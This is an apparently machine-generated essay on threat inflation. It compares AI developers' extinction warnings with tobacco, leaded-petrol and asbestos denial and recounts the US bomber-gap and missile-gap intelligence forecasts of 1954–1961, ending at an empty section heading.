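# When Those Who Gain from Fear Overstate a Danger: From the Missile Gap to AI Companies' Warnings

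## What it means to inflate a danger, and why AI warnings raise the question

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, likelier or nearer than the evidence available at the time supports. Political scientists use the term mostly for American foreign policy, where critics have accused officials, generals and arms makers of overstating what an enemy could do. Critics have made similar accusations against computer consultants, counter-terrorism contractors and sellers of security software. Since 2023 they have also accused the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), some of whose executives say that the technology could escape human control or kill everyone. In the AI case, the people giving the warning also make the technology they warn about.

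Manufacturers have seldom publicized the dangers of their own products. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in mid-December 1953 because two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they decided on a campaign to persuade smokers that the link was unproven. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the two reactions and adds that even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk from its reactors. This contrast raises the question of why an industry would volunteer the kind of claim that cigarette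 makers resisted for four decades.

### Three industries that denied the harm

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* dates the first solid evidence against cigarettes to 1950. The tobacco companies responded by forming the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they announced in January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The Los Angeles Times (1994) put the committee's first-year budget at $1.2 million. The committee publicly maintained that the science was unsettled and that the industry would pay for more research. Privately, Hill & Knowlton's staff called the cancer findings "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health". The harm was officially recognized in 1964, when a committee of the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking contributed substantially to deaths from certain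 diseases. The concealment was not proved until the 1990s, when lawsuits and whistleblowers brought out the companies' internal papers. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, researchers learned from these papers that the firms had known of the dangers and hidden them.

The makers of leaded petrol had hardly studied its dangers. General Motors wanted tetraethyl lead in fuel to stop engines knocking, and in 1922 the US Surgeon General asked the company how it would affect public health. Thomas Midgley, its chief chemist, replied that the firm had given the question "very serious consideration ... although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead. Within three years the additive had killed about a dozen workers in the plants that made it. A government committee then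 studied 252 people for seven months, found no good grounds for a ban, and asked for longer research that the government never carried out. For the next forty years, General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, ran and paid for all the studies of it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, count 50 to 70 years between the early warnings and the phase-out in the United States and Europe. Needleman was a party to this dispute, since the industry attacked his work on lead and children's intelligence, but much of the story rests on the companies' letters.

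Asbestos makers knew by the 1930s that the dust scarred lungs. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos, praised a trade magazine for leaving out British articles on the disease and wrote "the less said about asbestos the better", according to a 1978 report reproduced by Common Dreams (2024). In 1936 nine companies financed animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they owned the results and approved any publication. The laboratory's director, LeRoy Gardner, told them in 1943 that 8 of 11 mice exposed to long asbestos fibres had developed malignant lung tumours, evidence he called "suggestive but not conclusive". Johns-Manville, which mined and sold the fibre, began labelling its bags in 1968, but the label did not mention cancer. These details come from the Illinois Appellate Court's *Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex* (2011), in which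 the judges overturned a jury's finding of conspiracy. They saw evidence that each of the two defendant companies had kept quiet independently, but none that they had agreed to do so. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, judges the industry more harshly, saying that it developed the evidence on cancer with its insurers and then systematically suppressed it.

### Confession or sales pitch

People infer from these histories that outsiders should believe an AI company when it says its product could end civilisation. They reason that companies usually understate the harm their products do, because admitting it invites lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and that a company giving such a warning is therefore speaking against its own interest. Courts reason in a similar way when they admit hearsay because the statement damaged the speaker.

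But the courts' rule applies only if the statement really went against the speaker's interests, and Kayser-Bril denies that the AI warnings did. He argues that talk of future catastrophe drew politicians away from discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they had built. As evidence he notes that official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that in September 2023 the President of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the industry's voluntary rules. He has no equivalent of the Hill & Knowlton memos to show that anyone planned this sequence of events, and he himself thinks a secret plan unlikely. His more useful observation is that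 companies still deny harms. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their platforms for addiction. Technology companies can dispute a present harm in court while others in the same business warn of a future one.

The wider version of the rival argument does not depend on AI. Agencies and companies have often overstated dangers because they gained from doing so. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, explains why they get away with it. When a response to a threat brings large benefits to a few organisations and spreads its cost thinly over all taxpayers, those organisations have a strong reason to promote the threat, and hardly anyone has a reason to spend time checking it. The promoters usually hold the information as well, since very few people can find out for themselves where a foreign country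 keeps its missiles. An AI developer has much the same advantage when it describes a model it has not released.

An air force that warns of enemy bombers is a protection seller, because it warns of a danger that others create and offers the defence against it. An AI developer that warns about its own systems is giving an own-product warning. Its position resembles that of the cigarette makers, but they played down the danger of their product. Neither group of past cases fits AI developers well, and a careful comparison needs some definitions.

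### Three questions for any warning

In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays, Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". The book acknowledges that many scholars find the definition imperfect. One problem is that the word "attempt" implies a motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. Another is that disinterested analysts are scarce in a field where the agencies hold the data. The definition at the start of this section leaves out motive and compares a claim with the evidence available when it was made. We can make that comparison by asking three questions.

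The exact wording of a claim matters, especially the difference between what could happen and what will. The Cato Institute's chapter describes someone warning beginners on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, with stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story is true, but the listener gets a wrong idea of the risk because the speaker leaves out the probability. Worst-case estimates mislead in the same way when people repeat them as forecasts.

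*What did the evidence then support?* This question is about what was known when the warning was given. In the Illinois case, a woman had fallen ill from fibres that her first husband carried home on his clothes between 1953 and 1956. The judges considered what was known in those years, not what doctors knew in 2011, and held that nobody could reasonably have foreseen her illness. The best evidence is an independent check, meaning a test by someone who has access to the facts and no stake in the answer. Leaded petrol had no such check for four decades.

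*Who gained?* A speaker may gain money, a budget, power or standing from a warning. That does not make the warning false. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. A listener should, however, want more independent support before acting on the word of someone who stands to gain.

These questions separate whether a warning matched the evidence at the time from whether the danger proved real, which hindsight tends to merge. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has made no mistake if the day stays dry, since three in ten such days do. A forecaster who sees a 70 per cent chance and says rain is certain has inflated the danger, even if it rains. Reassurance, too, can be reasonable on the evidence and still turn out to be wrong. In 1944 the National Cancer Institute turned down Gardner's request for money to repeat his asbestos experiment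 on mice, because he had no proper control group and some strains of mice develop lung tumours anyway. The doctors on the committee had sound reasons to give those 11 mice little weight, even though asbestos does cause lung cancer.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes honest misjudgement of a threat, fear that spreads through a population without any push from above, and inflation of a threat beyond what the speaker believes. Only the last involves deceit. A person can also hold a motivated belief, which is sincere but partly shaped by his own interest. The history of lead includes examples of deceit and of something close to motivated belief. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom the Ethyl Corporation paid as a consultant, wrote privately in May 1925 that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted lead kept away from the public. A week later he told a government conference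 that leaded petrol was safe. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the lead companies financed, seems to have believed what he said. He had found lead in Mexican farmers who lived far from any industry and concluded that the metal was natural in the body and harmless at ordinary levels. In 1965 a journal asked him to review a paper by the geochemist Clair Patterson, who argued that ordinary levels were themselves the result of pollution. If Kehoe had known that Patterson was right, he would have had good reason to oppose publication. He recommended it instead, expecting critics to refute the paper.

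Outsiders can tell Hayhurst from Kehoe only because both men's letters survive. For a living executive, that kind of proof may be decades away, as it was for tobacco. The Cato Institute's chapter argues that leaders mostly mislead on purpose, and that scholars are too quick to blame misperception because that explanation is flattering to analysts and no threat to powerful institutions. That may be true of some episodes, though Cato opposes most American military commitments and so has its own position to defend. Outsiders can still judge that a danger has been inflated without knowing whether the speaker was sincere, because a sincere speaker can inflate a danger as much as a liar can, and may be more persuasive.

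### Reference classes, base rates and the prevention paradox

A homeowner whose builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks can ask how long the builder's last ten kitchens took. Those ten kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how a new one will turn out. The choice of class is open to argument, since all kitchens in old houses might be a better guide and might give a different answer. Much of the disagreement over AI warnings is about which reference class to use. People who compare AI companies to tobacco companies take the warnings as admissions that the product is dangerous, while people who compare them to arms makers take the warnings as a way to sell it.

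A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class. If 50 car alarms went off in a street last year and one of them was set off by a thief, the base rate of theft is one in 50, and it is sensible for residents to stay in bed. A new alarm should raise their estimate of the chance of theft only to the extent that thieves are more likely than passing lorries to set it off.

The same arithmetic shows how the two readings of a company's confession differ. Imagine 100 companies, of which 10 make something catastrophically dangerous, and suppose 8 of those 10 issue a warning (the numbers are invented). If warnings hurt the companies that issue them, perhaps only 9 of the 90 harmless companies issue one too, so 8 of the 17 warnings are true, or 47 per cent. If warnings attract investors and friendly regulation, perhaps 54 of the 90 do, so 8 of the 62 warnings are true, or 13 per cent.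 The only difference is how often harmless companies issue warnings, so the argument over AI depends heavily on how much a warning helps or hurts the company that gives it.

Anyone who scores old warnings by whether disaster followed will count some successes as false alarms, because successful prevention makes a danger look afterwards as if it never existed. If a town council salts the roads before a frost and nobody crashes, residents complain about the money wasted on salt. This is called the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists use the phrase for a measure that helps a population a good deal but each member very little. The paradox also lets people who did inflate a danger claim to have averted it. Lead in petrol was not subject to this problem because scientists had measured the harm before governments acted. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell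 by half and the average American's blood lead by 37 per cent. Nobody can measure the harm of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred, so the better evidence usually comes from people who faced the same danger and did little about it, like a neighbouring town that left its roads unsalted.

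## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

The bomber gap was the belief, common in Washington in the mid-1950s, that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. A warning about bombers is easier to check than most, because anyone with photographs of an airfield can count the bombers on it. But officials and senators argued about the gap for more than a year before they could photograph Soviet airfields, and by early 1957 a few dozen Soviet aircraft had led to a forecast of 800.

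The fear had a reasonable origin. American experts had recently underestimated the Soviets, who tested an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years sooner than the experts had predicted, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, only nine months after the first American one. In 1953 an American military attaché also saw a new four-engined jet at Ramenskoye, an airfield south of Moscow. This was the Myasishchev M-4, which NATO later named the Bison, and it looked equivalent to the American B-52, which was only then going into production. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane (1992), photographs from the 1954 May Day show in Moscow shook American analysts because the bomber, unlike several earlier Soviet aircraft, was not based on a British or American design. President Eisenhower had told his scientific advisers that March that the Soviets might use the Bison in a surprise attack.

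### The flypast of July 1955

The best-known episode is the Soviet Aviation Day show at Tushino airfield, near Moscow, in July 1955. A formation of Bison bombers flew past the reviewing stand, circled out of sight and flew past again, and foreign observers counted the same aircraft more than once.

Accounts of the trick differ on the numbers. In the CIA history, ten aircraft made several passes, which led to reports of more than 30. In *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA essay by one of the agency's historians, the ten flew in different formations and looked like at least 20. Popular histories often describe ten aircraft flying past and returning with eight more, so that observers counted 28 aircraft when there were 18.

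The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. The U-2 history gives no source for the circling. The essay relies on a later book by the British scholar Lawrence Freedman and states only that these "appear to have been" the same aircraft. It also places the Bisons' surprise appearance on Aviation Day in one paragraph and at a May Day display in another. Neither account cites a Soviet document or anyone who took part.

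In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that a hoax had inflated their estimate of Soviet bombers, because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to raise the count and had let through evidence that led analysts to lower it. They did not mention the flypast in their seven paragraphs on heavy bombers. The one count they considered beyond any possibility of hoax was from 26 April 1956, when competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears (Tupolev Tu-95 turboprop bombers) in the air together.

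The circling probably happened, since the CIA's own historians accept it, but the number of aircraft and the motive are uncertain. An air force with few new bombers might send them past a large crowd twice without thinking of American analysts.

The flypast also explains less of the overestimate than is often claimed. Analysts assumed that only part of a fleet is fit to fly on any given day, so 20 aircraft overhead implied up to 40 in all. If the Soviets had only ten, the flypast led analysts to overcount by about 30. It mattered more as a sign of speed, because the Soviets had shown their first Bison in 1954 and seemed to have 40 a year later. The forecasts of hundreds of bombers came from what analysts then assumed about the years ahead.

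### From aircraft seen to aircraft forecast

The US intelligence agencies set out their agreed forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), where an agency that disagreed could record its dissent. In 1954 the agencies expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the same date. It put current strength at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, and called the evidence that any Bears had reached operational units "tenuous".

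To get from 75 aircraft to 700, analysts needed to know how fast Soviet factories could build bombers and how many the Soviet leaders wanted. The usual way to estimate a factory's capacity begins with its floor:

*aircraft per month = (floor area ÷ area per worker) × hours per worker × shifts ÷ labour hours per aircraft*

The last term shrinks as the factory builds more aircraft. American aircraft makers had known since the 1930s that each time the total number built doubles, the next airframe takes about a fifth less labour, a pattern called the learning curve.

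An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a forecast. A hall of 300,000 square feet, with one worker to every 100 square feet, holds 3,000 people, who work about 500,000 hours a month. If the first bomber takes a million hours, it occupies the hall for two months. By the 128th, after seven doublings, a bomber takes about 210,000 hours and the hall turns out more than two a month. A second shift raises output to nearly five a month, or almost 60 a year, and a second factory raises it to about 115 a year. An observer outside the fence can estimate the size of the hall and count some of the aircraft that leave it. He has to assume the second shift, the second factory and the rate of learning, usually from American experience, and the effects of these assumptions multiply.

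Because capacity shows only what a country could build, the analysts of March 1956 based their forecast of what the Soviet Union would build on their idea of what its leaders needed. They judged that Moscow would think it essential to be able to strike American nuclear forces, that it would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do so until 1959, and that it would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. They also assumed that the Soviet long-range air force would keep all its existing units. It had 1,145 aircraft, of which 760 were ageing copies of the American B-29. If newer types replaced the old ones and the units came closer to full strength, the force would have 1,400 aircraft in mid-1959, half of them Bisons and Bears. Much of this forecast fleet was there to fill places in existing regiments. To reach 1,400, the analysts estimated that Soviet factories would build 700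 Bisons and 460 Bears, but the paragraph that gives these totals does not show how they were calculated.

The analysts acknowledged how weak their estimates were. "We lack sufficient intelligence to estimate with a confidence that satisfies us", they wrote of the planned size of the Soviet force. They warned that their figures described what the Soviet Union could and was likely to acquire, but that they could not say with confidence that it would. They noted that Moscow might prefer to concentrate on guided missiles, which is roughly what it did. By May 1957 they were describing the forecast for 1960 as resting more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence, and conceded that they might have deceived themselves.

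The forecasts for Bisons and Bears together moved as follows. The 1954 figure covers jets only, and the last two include tankers.

| Date of estimate | Heavy bombers forecast | Forecast for |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | about 100 | mid-1959 |
| March 1956 | 700 | mid-1959 |
| August 1956 | 220 | mid-1957 |
| January 1957 | 800 | mid-1960 |
| November 1957 | 250–450 | 1959 |
| 1958 | 100–150 | 1959 |

The March 1956 forecast was thus about five to seven times what the same agencies expected for the same year when they had two more years of evidence. The oldest forecast, made before the flypast, came closest. Soviet factories built about 125 aircraft of the M-4 family, including prototypes and the improved 3M version, before production stopped in 1963. The CIA essay gives a lower total of fewer than 100. The Soviets seem never to have been satisfied with the Bison, which fell short of its intended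 range. The Bear did better, and about 100 served throughout the Cold War.

### The hearings and the money

The analysts' caveats stayed in top-secret documents, and the Senate heard a more confident account. Early in 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force's chief of staff, testified to the Armed Services Committee that Soviet Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. He added that the Soviet Union would keep its lead for some time "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting", a condition that relied on an American forecast. His comparison also left out the B-36, an older American bomber with intercontinental range, and the B-47, a medium jet bomber already in service. The Air Force estimated that there were almost 100 Bisons, while the agreed estimate was that Soviet factories had built about 40 by July 1956.

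In April 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, opened hearings on the state of American airpower. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger in long-range airpower from 1958 on. Magazines took up the theme, and in May *U.S. News and World Report* ran the headline "Is U.S. Really Losing in the Air?" The administration had already asked for money to raise B-52 production from 17 to 20 aircraft a month. Congress went further, and by early July, just before the first U-2 flew over the Soviet Union, it had given the Air Force roughly $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested for the coming year.

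### What the U-2 photographed

The U-2 was a light, unarmed CIA aircraft that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. Eisenhower approved flights over the Soviet Union on 21 June 1956, largely to find out whether the claims about bombers and missiles were true. The first flight, on 4 July, crossed several airfields to count Bisons. The second passed over the Moscow factory that built them. By 10 July the U-2 had made five flights over the country, and a Soviet protest that evening led Eisenhower to stop them.

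The declassified record does not support the claim in some popular histories that one of these flights made the error worse. In that story, the pilot Martin Knutson photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad on 9 July, and analysts multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases, unaware that they were looking at the whole fleet. But the two flights of 9 July covered eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia, and the flight to Leningrad took place on 4 July. Interpreters found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases in the July photographs. Knutson may have photographed Bisons at some other airfield, but no multiplication appears in the estimates. The story also traces a figure of 150 to 250 bombers by 1958 to his photograph. That figure comes from the November 1957 NIE, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), and it was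 a reduction from the previous year's estimate, which had put 220 in service by the middle of 1957.

The CIA history gives the opposite version, in which the U-2 ended the bomber gap at once and its photographs let interpreters write "finis" to the controversy. The CIA was a better judge than the Air Force because it had no bombers to buy, but it had reason to play up the success of its own spy plane. The photographs covered nine of the roughly 25 bases that analysts believed the Soviet long-range units used, and a faulty shutter spoiled much of the film from one flight. Observers had seen 22 Bisons in the air that April, so those aircraft had to be based somewhere. Empty runways at nine bases were strong evidence against a fleet of almost 100, but they could not show how many bombers the Soviets would build by 1960.

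The forecasts therefore continued after the flights, and the estimate of 800 bombers dates from January 1957, five months after interpreters had finished with the film. This was partly because the CIA's security office cleared so few people to see the photographs that many of the analysts who wrote estimates could not use them. The forecast was eventually dropped after the bombers failed to appear. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), a memorandum of 16 May, compares the 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears believed to be in Soviet units with the 90 and 130 forecast for that summer. Officials conceded that this called the figure of 800 into question, but they advised against an immediate correction because they expected better evidence within months and did not want to revise one part of the military forecast without the rest.

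The NIE of November 1957 cut the forecast for 1959 to between 250 and 450 Soviet bombers. The 1958 NIE cut it to between 100 and 150, because analysts thought the Soviets had probably given up the idea of a rapid build-up with their existing bombers. The President's son John Eisenhower later compared the two estimates for the White House staff secretary in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

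### Who gained

The Air Force gained most directly, through the extra appropriation and the faster production of B-52s. The July photographs led the White House to turn down the Air Force's requests for still more B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets, but nobody could tell Congress the reason. In November 1956 the CIA produced lower figures for Bison production without naming their source. Some members of Congress suspected that the earlier figures had been inflated to win money for the Air Force, and others that the White House had ordered the lower ones to save money.

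Both suspicions were fair, since both services had money at stake. The Army's intelligence chief was right to refuse to endorse the forecast of 800 bombers, but the Army competed with the Air Force for funds and stood to gain if the Soviet air threat looked smaller. The Air Force's public claims went well beyond the estimate its own intelligence officers had agreed to. Twining and LeMay had reasons to believe what they told the senators, but their budget also depended on it, so it is harder to establish whether they believed it.

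Boeing gained orders whether or not it lobbied for them. It built 744 B-52s before production ended in 1962, but the gap accounts for only some of them, because the Air Force wanted the aircraft before anyone in the West had photographed a Bison. Symington gained national standing and sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960.

Soviet leaders gained prestige by having bombers make a few passes over an airfield. In 1957, American analysts concluded that Moscow might welcome an overestimate of its bomber force because it would strain the American economy and make Washington cautious in a crisis. The overestimate also helped secure funding for more B-52s, which the Soviet bomber force never came close to matching.

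## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was the belief, common in Washington from late 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and neither side could shoot one down. The belief grew out of the bomber gap. By late 1957 American analysts could no longer defend their forecasts of Soviet bombers, but they still thought Moscow wanted a large nuclear force aimed at the United States, so they concluded that it must be building missiles instead. Soviet leaders had indeed turned to missiles, but the analysts greatly overestimated how many they would build. They thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the middle of 1961, when it actually had four launchers.

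### Sputnik and the Gaither report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an ICBM, which Western analysts called the SS-6. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and a second satellite followed in November. Meanwhile, American rockets were blowing up on the launch pad. The satellites proved that Soviet engineers had a powerful and reliable rocket, but not that the Soviet Union would deploy it as a weapon in large numbers. The SS-6 was a clumsy weapon because its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each launch site needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment.

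Eisenhower had already asked a committee of outside experts for a second opinion on how to improve early warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians. Historians call its secret report of 7 November 1957 the Gaither report, after the committee's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The journalist Fred Kaplan summarised the report's argument at the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In a "year of maximum danger", which he believed was 1961, the Soviet Union would be able to destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate in strength. The message soon reached the newspapers, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cites one headline, "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

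The committee had a serious point, because even a modest number of missiles could easily hit bombers parked on known airfields. But when the danger would arrive depended on how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles. The members had only official intelligence on that, and they could not know how little evidence supported it.

### The forecasts in order

*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter from the early 1970s, dates the controversy to a special National Intelligence Estimate of December 1957. In it, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort. They expected the first operational missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought the Soviet Union could have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who wrote many of the missile estimates, gave these dates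 in a November 1968 paper, which the CIA filed with its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

Other accounts differ. The Arms Control Association writes that in late 1957 the CIA forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs for 1960 and the Air Force 500. Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA booklet *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, dates the 500 to the end of 1962, or to 1961 if the Soviets began a crash programme, and mentions 100 for 1959 or 1960. The two figures may therefore be for different dates in the same forecast. Kaplan also writes that the Air Force took the 500 from its bomber forecast and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs", but none of the agreed bomber forecasts from 1954 to 1958 was 500. Parkinson and Potter explain instead that the December estimate defined a substantial force as 500 missiles, and analysts were asking how soon the Soviet Union could have that many.

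Soviet engineers then tested fewer missiles than the forecasts required. They had fired only six ICBMs by August 1958. That month, Senator Symington brought Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, to see CIA director Allen Dulles. Lanphier knew that a new missile needed at least 20 tests. He reasoned that a country about to deploy 100 must have fired many more than six, and told Dulles that CIA staff were misleading him. Dulles had an Air Force colonel look for the missing tests. The colonel's committee found none and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few for the forecast deployment, but the forecast was wrong.

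A panel of missile experts from industry and the armed forces faced the same contradiction a year later. In November 1958 the panel expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959 they had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate", and that the Soviets might deploy ten missiles in the short term and would have no more than 400 to 500 by late 1962.

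The intelligence agencies accepted the slower pace in NIE 11-8-59, which they approved in February 1960. They now counted launchers rather than missiles, because launchers determine how many missiles a country can fire at once. They forecast 35 Soviet launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In August 1960 they could not agree on one forecast and printed three, with 36 dissenting footnotes. They lowered the figures in June 1961 and again in September, to 10 to 25 launchers.

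The first two rows of the table come from the Arms Control Association, and the third comes from Stoertz. The 1957 forecasts are for missiles, and the later ones are mainly for launchers.

| Date of estimate | Source | Forecast | Forecast for | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 | 1960 | 4 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 | 1960 | 4 |
| December 1957 | Agreed estimate | 500 possible | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 4 |
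| February 1960 | Agreed estimate | 35 | mid-1960 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Agreed estimate | 140–200 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Agreed estimate | 350–450 | mid-1963 | 91 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 640 | mid-1963 | 91 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 400 | mid-1963 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 700 | mid-1963 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 200 | mid-1963 | 91 |
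| June 1961 | Agreed estimate | 50–100 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Agreed estimate | 10–25 | September 1961 | 4 (mid-1961) |

The last column comes from Parkinson and Potter and counts launchers, as CIA analysts reconstructed them later in the 1960s. The Arms Control Association gives a lower figure of two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960. Both figures can be right if some launchers had no missile of their own. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives four Soviet ICBMs, which seems to be the launcher count. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, and it never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

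### What the Soviet Union could build

Before 1960, analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could have if it made a large effort and nothing went badly wrong, rather than how many it would probably have. Politicians then compared that possible force with the number of missiles the United States planned to build, which tended to make the United States look behind. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future", and people who repeated the ratio often overlooked the word "could".

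In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", while the new ones were estimates of what the Soviets would probably do. Democrats suspected a trick. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a secret hearing by demanding to know why the government had changed the basis of its estimates, and the committee's lawyer cross-examined Dulles until the session ended. Dulles answered that the agencies also had more evidence than before.

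The suspicion was understandable, because an administration accused of neglecting defence had adopted a method that made the danger look smaller. But it was the better method, since a government needs to know what an enemy is likely to have as well as the worst it might have. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief asked for estimates of both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had.

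Even after Gates's change, the "probable" figure of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had changed the question but still assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely, which seemed reasonable because the Soviets kept testing it. They later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a small number and press on with a better missile. The Soviets limited the SS-6 for their own reasons and would have done so even if nobody in Washington had raised the alarm, so the small deployment was not a case of the prevention paradox.

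### The Air Force against the CIA

In the mid-1950s the CIA had no authority to analyse foreign armed forces, which was the military services' job. It became involved through its economic work. Edward Proctor's section, which estimated Soviet military spending, studied photographs that American attachés had taken of new Bison bombers in Moscow. The tail numbers ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built bombers in batches of ten, but Proctor's staff worked out that it built them in batches of five, which halved the estimated rate of production. CIA scientists later studied Soviet missiles by recording their test flights with radar and radio receivers.

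By 1960 nobody had identified an operational ICBM site outside the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and the Air Force and the CIA disagreed about what that meant. Air Force intelligence officers argued that the collectors were missing the sites. Their chief, General James Walsh, argued that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, not just a force large enough to deter an attack. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, said in briefings that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

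Dulles ordered the agencies to pool their evidence. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared, and the chairman of the interagency missile committee, himself an Air Force colonel, in effect had to subpoena it from his own service. A working group then evaluated about 95 places. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range. It rated none of the others probable and four possible, left twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

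The first group had reported by April 1960. A second group went through the evidence again, covering about six sites a day. One of its members, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, credits the group in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* with putting aside the positions of their own agencies. In August, most of the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had deployed only about ten ICBMs, but their forecasts for later years stayed high.

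Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, had a stronger objection to the high figures. He and his colleagues had asked American contractors what it took to set up missile bases. He calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. U-2 aircraft might have missed a launch pad, but it was hard to explain how every intelligence source had missed so many workers.

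The CIA nevertheless backed a forecast of 400 ICBMs for mid-1963. At the JFK Library forum, Kaplan attributed this to analysts' beliefs about Soviet aims. Almost everyone in American intelligence thought the Soviets were planning to destroy the American bomber force in a first strike, which they could not do with only 40 or 50 missiles.

As in the bomber gap, the highest figures were the most useful to the Air Force. Other officials discounted the low forecasts of the Army and Navy, its rivals for money, but these turned out to be the closest. Still, the services' interests explain less of the error than this suggests. In February 1960 the Air Force forecast 185 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, within the agreed range of 140 to 200, and its forecasts were higher than everyone else's only for later years. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for the next 18 months was as wrong as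 the Air Force's. It had an interest in being taken seriously on military matters, but that gave it no reason to prefer high numbers.

Secrecy helped spread the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to outside contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force financed. RAND's analysts saw only the Air Force's figures or the Strategic Air Command's, which were even higher. To be cautious, they checked whether their conclusions about the bomber force would hold if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but they did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

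### Why satellites settled the matter

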